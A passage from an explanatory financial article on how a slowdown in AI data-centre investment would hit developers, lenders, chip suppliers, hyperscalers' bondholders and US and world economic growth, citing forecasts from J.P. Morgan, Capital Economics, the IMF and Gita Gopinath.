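Losses on the debt would depend on why spending stopped growing. It might stop because companies can't get permission to build. Cembalest noted in September that Texas had just imposed a temporary moratorium on data centres. J.P. Morgan Asset Management cites an estimate that local opposition blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects in the first half of 2026. Fewer new data centres would make existing ones more valuable, so loans for finished buildings would be safer, though chip makers would still lose sales.

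If spending stops growing because customers want less computing, rents fall too. Developers who have to refinance would be affected early. Suppose a data centre cost $1 billion and has an $850 million construction loan that falls due when the building opens. If its value has dropped by 20%, a new lender offering 85% of the value will lend only $680 million. Even if the tenant is paying its rent in full, the developer has to find the remaining $170 million, which is more than the $150 million the owners contributed at the start.

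Some of the owner's other bills are almost as fixed as the interest. In Ohio, large new data centres generally have to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they have contracted, whether they use it or not. The rule protects households from paying for power lines that nobody needs. But a half-empty data centre can't save much on electricity capacity, and a lender who takes it over may inherit the bill.

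Loans secured by chips would become harder to repay later in the decade. The contracts behind CoreWeave's August loan start to run out around 2029. If JPMorgan is right, spending will have been flat for about a year by then, and new customers for the chips may be hard to find.

Hyperscalers' bondholders might gain from a slowdown. If a company's capex stops growing while its cash flow keeps rising, it needs to borrow less. JPMorgan's credit strategists thought a levelling off in capex would make the supply of bonds more predictable, which should help bond prices. Slower spending would reduce the risk to Microsoft's or Alphabet's lenders unless the company's revenue was falling too.

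The suppliers' shareholders and the weaker developers' lenders would therefore probably lose money first. The hyperscalers' rents and guarantees protect many of the other lenders.

### Companies rich enough to carry on

Investment booms normally end when money runs out. As Gross described it to Institutional Investor, companies build too much, returns fall, some go bankrupt and others buy their assets. Investors lose money, but the surplus eventually disappears.

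The hyperscalers can absorb losses that would have bankrupted a railway. Cembalest and colleagues call this a "double-edged sword" because it prevents defaults but lets companies keep overbuilding long after returns have become inadequate. Their rivals' spending gives them a reason to keep building. J.P. Morgan Asset Management calls the investment partly defensive, since a hyperscaler that missed the shift to AI could lose its dominant position. PIMCO describes the same fear of falling behind among telecoms companies in the 1990s.

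If the hyperscalers ran a deficit of $200 billion a year, the $1.5 trillion of extra debt that Aliaga thought they could carry would cover it for more than seven years.

Shareholders would probably object sooner. Gross wrote in November that even the strongest hyperscalers would one day reach their limit, and he had told Institutional Investor that "at some point, organic revenue has to arrive." Rich companies will probably delay a bust, but the case that they will prevent one is weaker, because every extra year of overbuilding adds data centres that need customers.

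### The wider economy

AI construction is now large enough to affect American economic growth. Van Nieuwerburgh's central projection puts it at an average of 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year through 2032, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

Growth measures the change in output, so investment adds to it only while investment is rising. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% fall in AI investment in 2028 would lower US growth by 0.1 percentage points. A 10% cut from Van Nieuwerburgh's average would equal 0.36% of GDP. Capital Economics may be using a smaller total, but imports probably explain much of the difference. When an American company cancels an order for a chip made in Taiwan, much of the lost output is Taiwanese. That fits Redwood's expectation that Asian economies closely tied to AI hardware would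 suffer more.

Growth would fall by more than 0.1 points because the earlier boost from spending would disappear too. If spending had grown by 50% the year before and imports took the same share, it would have added about 0.3 points to growth. The change from adding 0.3 points to subtracting 0.1 would lower growth by about 0.4 points.

Falling share prices could do much more damage. In its January 2026 *World Economic Outlook Update*, the International Monetary Fund estimated that if AI raised productivity less than investors hoped, a moderate fall in AI share prices, with tighter financial conditions, would lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points. Gita Gopinath, the IMF's former second-in-command, calculated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a worse crash, on the scale of the dotcom bust, would destroy about $20 trillion of American households' wealth.

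| Estimate | What goes wrong | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, November 2026 | AI investment falls about 10% | US growth 0.1 points lower |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| Gopinath, October 2025 | Crash on the dotcom scale | US growth about 2 points lower |

Most of the damage in Gopinath's scenario comes from households that spend less because their savings have shrunk. The IMF and Gopinath made their estimates before most of the 2026 increase in AI spending and borrowing, so the same shocks could now do more harm.

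A slump limited to chip shares would do much less damage than Gopinath's scenario, in which the whole market falls. The SOX lost 36% between June and early December 2026 without anything like a general crash in American shares. A general crash is more likely if the hyperscalers' own profits disappoint.

The damage also depends on who made the loans. After 2000 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost almost 80%, but the 2001 US recession lasted only eight months. Shareholders and bondholders took most of the losses, and the large banks survived. In 1873 a major bank was among the first to fail, and the United States had no central bank to lend to the others.

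AI lending in 2026 looks more like 2001 in this respect, since insurers, bond funds and other private lenders hold much of the riskier debt. These lenders can still spread losses, for example if savers withdraw money from bond funds and the funds have to sell assets. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that closer links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. Banks are most directly exposed through construction loans, such as JPMorgan's $9.6 billion for the Abilene campus. Developers normally expect to refinance these loans within a few years.
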